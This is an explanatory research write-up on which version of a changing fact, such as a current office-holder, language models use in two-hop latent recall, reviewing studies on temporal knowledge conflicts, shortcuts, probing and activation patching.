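# Which version of a changing fact does a language model use in multi-step recall?

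## Two-step questions whose middle fact changes

"The spouse of the US president" depends on who holds the office and who that person's spouse is. The office changes hands every four or eight years, so over the past two decades the phrase has meant Laura Bush, Michelle Obama, Melania Trump, Jill Biden and, since January 2025, Melania Trump again. A language model's training data may include all of these names. When a user asks for the president's spouse, the model can reply with a name without first writing down who the president is. The reply alone doesn't show which president the model used to get the name, or whether it used one at all.

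A two-hop question like this one needs two facts, and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. The bridge entity is the unstated middle answer, here the president. In latent chaining, the model combines the two facts internally without writing down the bridge entity. A version is the value that a changing fact has during one period, such as one president's term. The outdated version is the value that is no longer valid, and the updated version is the one that replaced it.

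Written steps make it much easier to see which version of a changing fact an answer relies on. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) contains a prompt about the spouse of the British head of government in which one line names Keir Starmer as prime minister and the next names Victoria Starmer as his wife. In latent chaining, the line naming the prime minister is missing, so researchers have to infer the version from the final answer or the model's internal state.

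Most of the direct evidence concerns either single facts that change, such as who holds an office, or two-hop chains whose facts don't change, such as the mother of the singer of a particular song. Conclusions about chains with a changing middle fact are therefore mostly inferences from these two bodies of work.

### Facts as functions of time

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat a relation as a function. If e is the song "Superstition", r₁ is "singer" and r₂ is "mother", then r₁(e) is Stevie Wonder and r₂(r₁(e)) is his mother, Lula. This notation has no place for a date, and a song's singer does not need one. A president does. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, add the missing argument: the correct answer for a subject and relation is a function of time that stays constant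 over one holder's tenure and jumps when the next tenure begins. With time included, the answer to a two-hop question is

r₂(r₁(e, t), t)

where e is the United States, r₁ is "president", r₂ is "spouse" and t is the date the question is about.

The date has to be precise enough to pick out one value. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives Barack Obama's presidency the validity period 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017, and calls a time span "transitional" for a fact if it lies partly inside and partly outside the fact's validity period. The year 2017 is transitional for Obama's presidency, so "the president in 2017" has two correct answers. This matters because many tests use whole years. TempLAMA, the test set that came with *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), has a separate query for each year in which a fact holds. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui reused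 TempLAMA in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), keeping only the years with a single correct answer.

### When the final answer separates the versions

Suppose someone asks a model in October 2026 for the spouse of the current president. The answer "Jill Biden" fits only the 2021–2025 term, so it points to an outdated version of the fact. "Melania Trump" is correct, but it fits both the term that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025. A model whose training data stopped in 2019 would give this correct answer from an outdated version. Finding the bridge entity inside the model would not show which version it used, because Donald Trump is the bridge entity in both terms. Asking for the president's vice-president instead of the spouse could help, since Mike Pence held that office in the earlier term and JD Vance holds it in the later one.

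A two-hop question is diagnostic if the outdated bridge entity, b, and the updated one, b′, lead to different final answers. If the second fact does not change, this means r₂(b) ≠ r₂(b′). *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of chained questions for testing models after artificial changes to their stored facts, includes a change only if it alters the final answer.

The second relation in a two-step question determines whether the answer shows which version of the changing fact a model used. For example, the laptop maker Dynabook belonged to Toshiba until 2018, when Sharp bought a majority stake, and it took its present name in January 2019. The country of Dynabook's owner is Japan on either version, because both parents are Japanese companies. A question about the owner's headquarters city is more useful because the answer depends on the owner. In 2017 Toshiba had its head office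 in Tokyo, and Sharp's was in Sakai, a city next to Osaka.

Both companies have since moved, Toshiba to Kawasaki and Sharp to the city of Osaka. So the second fact in this chain changes as well, and a model could take the owner from one period and the headquarters from another. That is a mixed-version chain, r₂(r₁(e, t₁), t₂) with t₁ and t₂ in different periods. Two periods give four combinations:

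| Owner as of | Headquarters as of | Bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | Toshiba | Tokyo |
| 2017 | 2026 | Toshiba | Kawasaki |
| 2026 | 2017 | Sharp | Sakai |
| 2026 | 2026 | Sharp | Osaka |

"Kawasaki" and "Sakai" come from mixed-version chains. When the second fact also changes, the diagnostic condition has to be stricter: no answer that follows from b in either period may also follow from b′ in either period. Dynabook meets this condition, since Tokyo and Kawasaki identify Toshiba, while Sakai and Osaka identify Sharp. It is harder to tell which period's version of the second fact the model used. "Osaka" could mean the city or the prefecture, which includes Sakai, and Sharp's head office was also in the city of Osaka before 2016.

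Some mixed-version chains have no answer. Ronald Reagan, the president in 1985, has no spouse in 2026 because he died in 2004. The reverse mixture, which pairs the president in 2026, Donald Trump, with his spouse in 1985, gives Ivana Trump. A scorer that sorts replies only into "old" and "new" would count her name as a miscellaneous error, although the model might have retrieved two true facts from different dates and wrongly combined them.

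### Three causes of an outdated answer

The simplest cause is that the fact changed after the model's training cutoff, the latest date represented in its training data, so the change cannot be in its weights. Elbadry and colleagues give the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff, which named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had taken office in January 2023.

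The same model named Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2020. The training cutoff doesn't explain this error, because the sale took place about four years before the cutoff. The training text may have mentioned the sale too rarely for the model to learn it, or the model may have stored both owners and recalled Toshiba, but one wrong answer isn't enough to tell which.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define the case in which both versions are stored and the old one wins. They call it parametric temporal conflict ("parametric" because the facts sit in the model's parameters). For a question q and a date cue c, meaning words in the prompt that fix a time, such as "As of 2024", it requires

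P(old | q) > P(new | q) and P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c).

The plain question favours the old answer, and the dated question clearly favours the new one. A further filter excludes facts that the model never learned. With the date cue present, the new answer must have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5 per cent for each piece of the name.

The filter makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues tested 8,746 changes of office-holder, from heads of state to football coaches, on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the plain question, every model scored the outdated holder higher for 53 to 54 per cent of the changes. Among the changes that passed the filter, only 4.1 to 10.3 per cent met both conditions. Llama-3.1-8B had 596 such cases among roughly 4,700 outdated preferences, or about one in eight. So a small model's preference for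 the old answer is weak evidence that it has stored the new one but scores it lower.

Larger and newer models may behave differently. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's administrative reform of July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. They counted a model as having learned the reform if it gave the correct new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models passed, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of the same addresses when the question did not mention the reorganisation. The study covers one event in one country, and its percentages do not share a denominator with those of Hossain and colleagues. Still, the preference for old versions does not seem marginal in current systems.

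The remaining cause is an update that the model recalls when asked directly but does not use in a chain. Much of the evidence comes from knowledge edits, which are targeted changes to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an edit that changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The edited models they tested recalled most of the new facts but failed most of the questions that depended on them. Ordinary training on new text can leave a similar gap. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), Li and Goyal found in 2025 that models memorised an update but still failed indirect questions whose answer it changed. Such a failure counts as reversion only if the model gives the answer that follows from the outdated version, since any other wrong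 answer shows only that the chain broke.

Phan and Nguyen's results come close to showing that current models can know an update without using it. OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all named the correct successor for each of the 29 old provinces that had merged into one with a different name. Phan and Nguyen also asked for the province of a ward, giving only the ward and its old district, so that the model had to recall the old province before mapping it to the new one. On those questions, 19 of the 20 models gave only the new province at most 11 per cent of the time.

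Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the reform abolished districts and a question that names one can reasonably be taken to ask for the old province. When the question used a post-reform ward name and no district, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of their answers. For these two models, the wording of the question seems to have determined whether they gave the old or the new province. This chain also differs from the president's spouse example because the reform changed its last step, not its middle one.

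Follow-up questions can help explain why a model answers "Jill Biden" when asked in October 2026 who the president's spouse is. If it also answers "Joe Biden" when asked who the president is, even with "As of October 2026" added to the question, the update is probably missing. If adding the date changes the answer from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model had both versions and favoured the old one. If it answers "Donald Trump" without the date, it has the update but didn't use it for the spouse question. The last two cases can be hard to separate because the direct and two-step questions are worded differently. A model with both presidents stored might favour Trump under one wording and Biden under the other, so an apparent failure to chain the facts could instead be a preference for the old version, triggered by the wording.

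### Reading and changing a model's internal state

We can't learn more from the answers alone, so the next step is to look inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer reads the vector at each position and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention copies information only from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately.

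The two positions that matter most in a two-hop question are the end of the bridge entity's description and the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", an example from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), these are "Imagine" and "is". In "The spouse of the US president is", they would be "president" and "is". Because information flows only forwards, a date cue can affect the vector at "president" only if it comes earlier in the prompt.

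After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Logits therefore show changes that don't alter the printed answer. For example, the logit for "Melania" may rise relative to the logit for "Jill" long before it is the higher of the two.

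A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. It usually computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the residual-stream vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To look for the version of a fact, researchers would collect vectors from many questions, label each with its version, train the classifier on some facts and test it on others. Yang and colleagues read the bridge entity without training anything. They take the vector at the end of the description, apply the model's final step to it early, and check how much probability falls on the first token of the bridge entity's name. With either method, a successful reading shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that later layers use it.

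Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. The researcher saves the vector from a run on one prompt, called the donor run, and copies it into the same place during a run on another prompt. Niwa and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", whose answers are Real Madrid and Juventus. They copy the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the patch raised the logit of the answer for the donor's year, lowered the logit of the other year's answer, and barely changed the logits of answers that were correct in neither year. The year had therefore changed the subject's vector in a way that affected the output.

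Elbadry and colleagues express the size of such an effect as a recovery score:

recovery = (d_patched − d_unpatched) / (d_donor − d_unpatched)

Here d is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the competing answer. Suppose d is 4 in the donor's run and −2 in the other run, and the patch raises the latter to 1. Recovery is then (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)), or one half. A score of 1 means the patched vector carried the whole difference between the runs, and 0 means it had no effect.

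Patching results are harder to interpret when a question involves two facts instead of one. For example, patching the vector at "president" from a 2022 prompt into a 2026 prompt may change the answer from Melania Trump to Jill Biden. The patched vector could have carried Joe Biden's identity, only the year, or Jill Biden's name, already retrieved.

### Right answers that bypass the bridge entity

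A model can reach the correct final answer by a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. For example, American news stories call the president's spouse the First Lady and give her name, so a model can learn the link between the office and the name as a single fact and never look up a marriage. Yang and colleagues expect several routes to contribute to one prediction, from simple word co-occurrence to real two-step recall, and they looked for signs of latent chaining even where it was not the main route.

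Outdated answers have the same weakness. A fully outdated chain for Dynabook would go through Toshiba to "Tokyo". But Dynabook's own head office is also in Tokyo, so a model that ignored the words "the owner of" would give the same answer without recalling any owner. Even the direct answer "Toshiba" may not show that the model recalls an outdated owner, because Toshiba sold laptops under the Dynabook name in Japan from 1989 and the two words must often appear together in text. Biran and colleagues screen for such cases by deleting part of the question. They discard an example if the model still outputs "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is".

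When facts change, a shortcut can also go out of date at a different time from the facts it bypasses. The link from the office to the First Lady's name and the link from the office to the president are separate associations, and new training text may update one before the other. A model could then name Donald Trump as president and Jill Biden as the president's spouse. This would not be a failure of two-step recall, because the model would have gone directly from the office to the spouse's name.

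## What answers alone can show

Researchers can turn follow-up questions about the single facts into a measurement by asking them for many chains and counting the answers.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, did this for facts that rarely change. (This is a different study from the one by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues described above.) They took the cases where a model answered both single-fact questions correctly and measured the share where it also answered the two-hop question correctly, which they call latent composability. Testing a changing fact requires calculating this share separately for the outdated and updated versions.

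### A success rate for each version

The test starts with questions about single facts. A model can recall the outdated chain if it answers that Joe Biden was president in 2023 and that his spouse is Jill Biden. For the updated chain, it must answer that Donald Trump is president in October 2026 and that his spouse is Melania Trump. The questions about the president need dates because a date can elicit an updated fact that the same question without a date does not.

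The diagnostic question comes next, "Who is the spouse of the US president?", with an instruction to give only the name. Yang and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank questions, which make a model less likely to explain its answer. They also discarded every reply in which the model named the bridge entity before the answer or listed several candidates.

It is harder to make current models answer without reasoning first, because many of them reason in text that the user doesn't see, and switching this off doesn't always work. Phan and Nguyen counted a reply as reasoned if the provider returned reasoning text or reported over 40 more tokens than the visible text could account for. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned on 3,056 of 3,057 questions even at its lowest setting. GPT-6 and several other models reasoned on 79 to 100 per cent of questions, although the request had disabled reasoning.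 These models' answers about Vietnamese wards are therefore weak evidence of latent chaining.

The researcher then sorts the answers into outdated, updated, mixed-version and other. Replies that name both versions are hard to sort. Phan and Nguyen used a program that scores each reply by the first province it names, but when they read a sample of replies that named the old province first, they judged that about a third settled on the new one. Allowing only one name per reply avoids most of this problem.

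The success rate for a version v is

(cases where the model knows chain v and gives its answer) / (cases where the model knows chain v)

Suppose a model answers diagnostic questions about 200 changes of office-holder. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| What the model knows | Cases | Outdated answer | Updated answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated chain only | 70 | 35 | 2 | 33 |
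| Updated chain only | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both chains | 90 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Neither chain | 30 | 3 | 1 | 26 |

The model has learned the outdated chain in 160 cases and gives the outdated answer in 80 of them (50 per cent). It has learned the updated chain in 100 cases and gives the updated answer in 22 of them (22 per cent). These rates cover different sets of questions, so it is fairer to compare the versions on the 90 cases where the model has learned both chains. In those cases, it gives the outdated answer 50 per cent of the time and the updated answer 20 per cent of the time. The raw totals of 84 outdated and 25 updated answers exaggerate the preference for outdated answers, because in 70 cases the model has learned only the outdated chain.

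In two of those 70 cases, the model gave the updated answer even though it had failed at least one of the single-fact questions for that chain. It may have guessed, used a shortcut, or got a single-fact question wrong despite knowing the fact. Some matches in the other rows could also be guesses or shortcuts, so the success rate is an upper limit on how often the model reached that version's answer by latent chaining.

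### Leaders of Olympic host countries

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, tested chains that include a changing fact, such as "Who was the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics?" To generate these questions, they joined a database table of Olympic Games to a table of national leaders, matching rows only if the country was the same and the dates overlapped. The answer is therefore the leader who was in office during the Games, in this case Roh Tae-woo.

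There were 396 questions in total. The two-hop questions name the Games, while the three-hop questions give only a number, such as "the 24th Summer Olympics", so the model also has to work out which Games that was. The bridge entity is the host of a past Games, which doesn't change, but the second fact, who the leader was, depends on time. The questions therefore test whether a model uses the date of the Games when choosing the leader.

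Kim and colleagues also report how often a model went wrong at one hop after getting the previous hop right. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Two-hop: correct | Two-hop: wrong leader after right host | Three-hop: correct | Three-hop: wrong host after right Games | Three-hop: wrong leader after right host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7 | 9.1 | 33.8 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 4.5 | 57.1 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
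| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.9 | 68.8 | 82.8 | 38.2 | 4.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.8 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 19.5 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79.8 | 35.1 | 48.0 | 26.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78.3 | 50.0 | 68.2 | 35.1 | 5.6 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 80.4 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 77.8 |

These are old models by now. The newest, IBM's Granite 3.1, came out in December 2024.

The hop errors are probably not evidence about latent chaining. Kim and colleagues instructed the models to answer the time questions with a short answer and a rationale that included dates. In a sample reply, GPT-4o first wrote that the 7th Winter Olympics took place in Cortina d'Ampezzo, Italy, in February 1956, and then named Giovanni Gronchi as president, so the bridge entity, Italy, appears in the text. Kim and colleagues don't say how they scored the separate hops, but they seem to have read them from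 these explanations, because a leader's name alone doesn't show which host country the model used.

The table also gives reason to think that most of Llama-3.1-70B's replies probably gave the leader without mentioning the host. The model answered 91.9 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, so at most 8.1 per cent of its replies had the right host and the wrong leader. If those replies made up 68.8 per cent of the replies with the right host, then only about 12 per cent of all replies can have had the right host (or 24 per cent if a wrong date also counted as an error). Llama is unlikely to have named so many leaders correctly while getting the host wrong in most cases.

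Those shorter replies might involve latent chaining, but they could also come from a shortcut that links the Games directly to a leader's name. The host country's head of state usually opens the Games, so articles about a particular Games often name that person. A leader from the wrong period also gets the same score as any other wrong name. For the 1988 Games, a model that recalled South Korea but ignored the year would score no better than one that named a French president.

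Kim and colleagues also added worked examples, in which each answer names the leader, gives the date and host of the Games, and then names the leader again. GPT-4's score on the two-hop questions rose from 67.2 to 92.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's fell from 63.1 to 39.4. These scores require correct dates as well as the correct name. Without the examples, GPT-4 already had the name right 88.4 per cent of the time, so much of its gain may have come from better dates.

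### Testing without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts before measuring anything. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and a model could give the right answer without recalling 1984.

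The researchers began with about 100,000 candidate questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them, which left 7,232 questions. For each model, they also removed questions it could answer without being told the subject, for example when "the person" replaced Johansson's name.

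The study tested 41 models available in 2024. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had latent composability of only 8.4 and 7.6 per cent. Scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's country of birth, the two models scored 82.6 and 84.5 per cent. When it was a year, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 per cent. (The study's abstract rounds this to 5 per cent.) The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country.

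When GPT-4o knew both facts and could write out its steps, it answered 92.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Missing facts alone therefore don't explain its low score without written steps. Shortcuts also made a large difference. Average latent composability was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the filters.

It is unclear what these results imply for a bridge entity such as the president, because the bridge entities in the study were countries, cities, universities and years, never people. Yang and colleagues suggest that country questions were easier because facts about a country often appear together in training data. If that is right, a famous president might behave more like a country and an obscure minister more like a year, but their data can't show whether this happens.

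### No-reasoning results on newer models

Scores have risen since then. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt required models to answer immediately, without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 31 and 7 per cent, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

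Greenblatt's questions differ from Yang and colleagues', so the scores aren't directly comparable. Greenblatt didn't search training text for shortcuts, but he combined facts that have little to do with each other. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900. He also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

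The best scores depended on filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The numbers contain nothing useful, but they give the model more token positions to compute over before it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent. Gemini's answers also may not all have been immediate, because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text.

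Few of his questions involve facts that change. Many use atomic numbers or the ages at which famous people died. Others use Nobel Prize and Oscar winners from particular years, and later winners don't change those facts.

The exceptions include each US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. One sample question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Colorado's number of seats. Colorado had seven seats until January 2023, which gives nitrogen, and has had eight since then, which gives oxygen. This makes it a diagnostic question with a changing bridge entity, although Greenblatt didn't design it as one and doesn't report how often models gave the outdated answer.

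One of the three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly also uses Texas's number of House seats. It adds that number to 1900 to get a year, then asks on what day of the month that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was born. Texas went from 36 seats to 38 in January 2023. Two people shared the 1936 prize, and Greenblatt used only years with a single winner, so the correct answer must be the 29th, the birthday of the 1938 winner, Enrico Fermi. The model's answer therefore fits the updated number. This is one question from a list of successes, and a random guess would be right about one time in 30, but a memorised link between Texas and the number 29 seems unlikely.

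This could become a proper test, because thirteen states gained or lost House seats after the 2020 census, and each could be paired with several second facts, such as elements, prize winners and the order in which states joined the union. MQuAKE-T, a question set that researchers have used mainly to test edited models, also contains real changes to facts.

### Why changing facts make shortcuts worse

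Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021, and throughout that time news stories about Germany mentioned her husband, Joachim Sauer. Her successor, Olaf Scholz, was in office for less than four years, and Friedrich Merz took over in May 2025. A model trained on these stories might answer "Joachim Sauer" when asked for the spouse of the German chancellor because it has memorised his name together with Germany and the chancellery.

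This kind of shortcut makes a model look better at latent chaining than it is. When the fact has changed, it can also make the model look more biased toward the outdated version than it is, because the outdated answer has often had much longer to become associated with the subject. In the invented table, the model gave 45 outdated and 18 updated answers in the cases where it knew both chains. If 30 of the 45 came from shortcuts and none of the 18 did, the chained answers would be 15 outdated and 18 updated, with no apparent preference for the outdated version.

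A shortcut filter therefore has to check both the outdated and the updated final answer. If it checks only the updated one, it could keep a question about the German chancellor that has a well-known outdated answer and an obscure updated one. The check with the subject deleted also has to cover both answers. If a model answers "Joachim Sauer" when asked for "the spouse of the chancellor", with no mention of Germany, its outdated answer to the full question is not good evidence of chaining. Replacing "spouse" with "husband" can also create a shortcut, because it points to Merkel, the only woman to have held the office.

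Checking both answers as strictly as Yang and colleagues did would eliminate almost every question about the spouse of a national leader, because the country and the spouse appear together in so many documents. Questions could instead ask for a less familiar fact, such as the day of the month on which the German chancellor was born. The answer would be 17 for Merkel, 14 for Scholz and 11 for Merz, and few documents mention these numbers in connection with the office. But models know fewer birthdays than spouses, so fewer questions would pass the single-fact stage, and a model would be more likely to guess a number correctly than a name.

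### Question format and recent facts

How researchers ask for the single facts can also change which version they find. Nakshatri and colleagues' evolveQA (2025) has 922 questions based on dated updates from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), accuracy on evolveQA's changing facts dropped by 6 to 31 per cent, and models often picked the current answer in multiple choice but gave an outdated one in their own words.

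A multiple-choice question lists the current answer, so the model only has to rank it above the other options. In a free answer, the model has to produce the name itself, as it must with the bridge entity in latent chaining. Testing the single facts by multiple choice would therefore count some updated facts as known even though the model rarely produces them. If the model then gave an outdated answer to the two-hop question, researchers could mistake its usual tendency to produce the old fact for a failure to chain the new one. Asking both the single-fact and two-hop questions in free-answer form avoids this mismatch.

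Asking for a start date along with the name can also help. Kim and colleagues tried this with DyKnow, an earlier test that sorts answers into correct, outdated and wrong. Human readers agreed with 69 per cent of its "outdated" labels when these were based on names alone, and with 95 per cent when they were also based on start dates. A start date would also separate Donald Trump's two terms as US president, which his name alone can't do. The date belongs only in the single-fact question, because asking for it in the two-hop question would prompt the model to write out part of the chain.

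Recent facts are a separate problem because a model may never have learned them. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy across countries, athletes and organisations was highest for 2010 to 2015 and dropped noticeably for 2020 to 2025.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two sets of 300 questions built from changes to Wikidata, one from late 2021 and the other from mid-2025. Without a search tool, Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, correctly answered 20.9 per cent of the older set and 7.0 per cent of the newer set. Part of this drop may come from differences in difficulty between the sets. Only the current answer is scored as correct, so the results can't show how many of the wrong answers were outdated.

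*LiveSearchBench* describes the drop as most pronounced on multi-hop questions, but Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy without search fell more on single-fact questions (from 30.7 to 8.0 per cent) than on the simpler multi-hop questions (from 14.0 to 5.0 per cent). Those multi-hop questions also have no bridge entity. They ask for the one thing that meets several conditions, such as the footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. Written reasoning barely changed the model's overall score on the newer set (from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent), as one would expect if the model lacked the facts, since writing out the steps can't supply them.

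## What date cues reveal about stored versions

A model that gives an outdated answer to a question without a date may still have stored the newer fact, because it sometimes gives the newer answer when a date is added. For example, a model might score Angela Merkel above Olaf Scholz on "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" but reverse the order when the question begins "As of 2023".

Hossain and colleagues built their study of parametric temporal conflict around such reversals. They took changes of office-holder from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. All the changes took place between 2010 and 2024, and every outgoing holder had served at least 180 days. The four models tested, Qwen-2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, are base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions or follow instructions.

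Hossain and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that the models gave the two names, averaged over each name's tokens, rather than having the models write an answer. The formal definition requires the newer name to be far more probable when the question has a date, but in practice they counted any lead. The recovery filter then removed changes for which the newer name was too improbable even with the date.

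All the figures in this table are percentages except the number of conflicts:

| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among these | Number of conflicts | Newer name ahead with a short date cue | Newer name ahead with a request for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2 | 4.1 | 101 | 61.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8 | 7.1 | 248 | 78.2 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6 | 8.5 | 481 | 79.4 | 15.4 |
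| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 10.3 | 596 | 80.5 | 19.3 |

The fifth column shows that the newer name came out ahead in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts when the cue "In 2020:" came before the plain question. Hossain and colleagues had selected the conflicts with a different wording, "As of 2020, who was …?", which puts the newer name ahead in every case by definition. The cue "In 2020:" leaves "who is" unchanged, so the date is usually enough without the switch to "who was". In the other 19 to 39 per cent, the newer name fell behind again with this cue, so the evidence that the model has stored the newer fact is weaker.

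### How much the date changes

Adding a date also moves some preferences in the wrong direction. Before the filter, Qwen-2.5-1.5B favoured the newer name for 47.0 per cent of all changes on the plain question and 47.5 per cent on the dated one. The date moved 2.4 per cent of the changes from the older name to the newer one, so it must have moved about 1.9 per cent the other way. Many of this model's apparent conflicts could therefore be near-ties that any change of wording might reverse. The date had a clearer effect on Llama, moving 7.3 per cent of the changes in the right direction and 2.8 per cent in the wrong one by the same calculation.

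The "newer" holder is also not always the current one. One change is from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France in 2012. Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017, so both names are out of date as answers to the plain question. The 8,746 changes involve only about 5,450 countries, companies, clubs and other subjects, so many subjects appear more than once, with a different pair of names each time. Pairs like this may help explain why all four models ranked the older name higher only slightly more than half the time, since there is no obvious reason why a model that has stored Macron as president should rank Hollande above Sarkozy.

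Ranking one name above another also doesn't mean a model will answer with either. Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely on 32 to 87 test conflicts per model. On the plain question, the models named the older holder in 0 to 10 per cent of cases and the newer one in 0 to 21 per cent. With "In 2020:" in front, they named the newer holder in only 1 to 15 per cent. Most replies named someone else or nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models often ramble in this way, so the result doesn't show that the newer facts are missing. But "conflict" in this study describes the order of two names, which may both be unlikely answers.

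Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, from 6.6 per cent of changes in the lowest case to 23.5 per cent in Llama (before the filter). The facts in conflict also differed between models. Of the 1,287 changes that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38, despite having the same architecture and training data. Researchers therefore can't use one list of conflicting facts for every model.

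### Copying a vector from the dated question

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the date has its effect. They ran the model on the dated question and copied the vector at the last token of the prompt into a run on the plain question, one layer at a time. They then counted how often the newer name moved ahead.

There were almost no flips in roughly the first 60 per cent of the layers. The flip rate then rose sharply and stayed high through the last layer. At the best layer it was 72 per cent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 85 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 82 per cent for both Mistral and Llama. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the preference for the outdated fact is located in an identifiable band of upper layers.

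The position of those layers suggests a simpler explanation. In Llama, the best layer is the last one, and in the other three models the last layer does almost as well as the best. Copying a vector from the last layer also copies the donor run's scores for the next token, so if the dated question favours the first token of "Scholz", the patched run will too. The patch would work regardless of how or where the model selected between Merkel and Scholz.

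This objection is an inference from how transformers work and from the layers Hossain and colleagues report. It is strongest for the last layer and weaker for the start of the band (layer 18 of 32 in Mistral). But even a vector in the middle of the band could contain an answer that earlier layers, or earlier positions in the prompt, had already selected.

Patching between questions about different subjects could distinguish the two explanations. The vector would be copied from a run on a question about the chancellor of Germany as of 2023 into a run on an undated question about the president of France. The answer should move towards Macron if the vector carries an instruction to use the 2023 version, and towards Scholz if it carries the finished answer. Hossain and colleagues patched only between two versions of the same question, where both explanations predict the same name.

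### Adding the average effect of a date

Their second intervention comes closer to this test because it doesn't use the vector from any single question. For each conflict, Hossain and colleagues subtracted the plain question's vector from the dated question's vector. They then averaged these differences over all conflicts for the same kind of office, which gives a direction Δ, and added a multiple of it to the plain question's vector:

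h′ = h + αΔ

Here h is the vector at the last token and α sets the strength. Averaging over many conflicts dilutes any one chancellor's name, so if the direction brings out the newer holder, it is probably doing something more general than promoting a particular name. The dilution is weaker with fewer conflicts, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B had only 101 across all five kinds of office.

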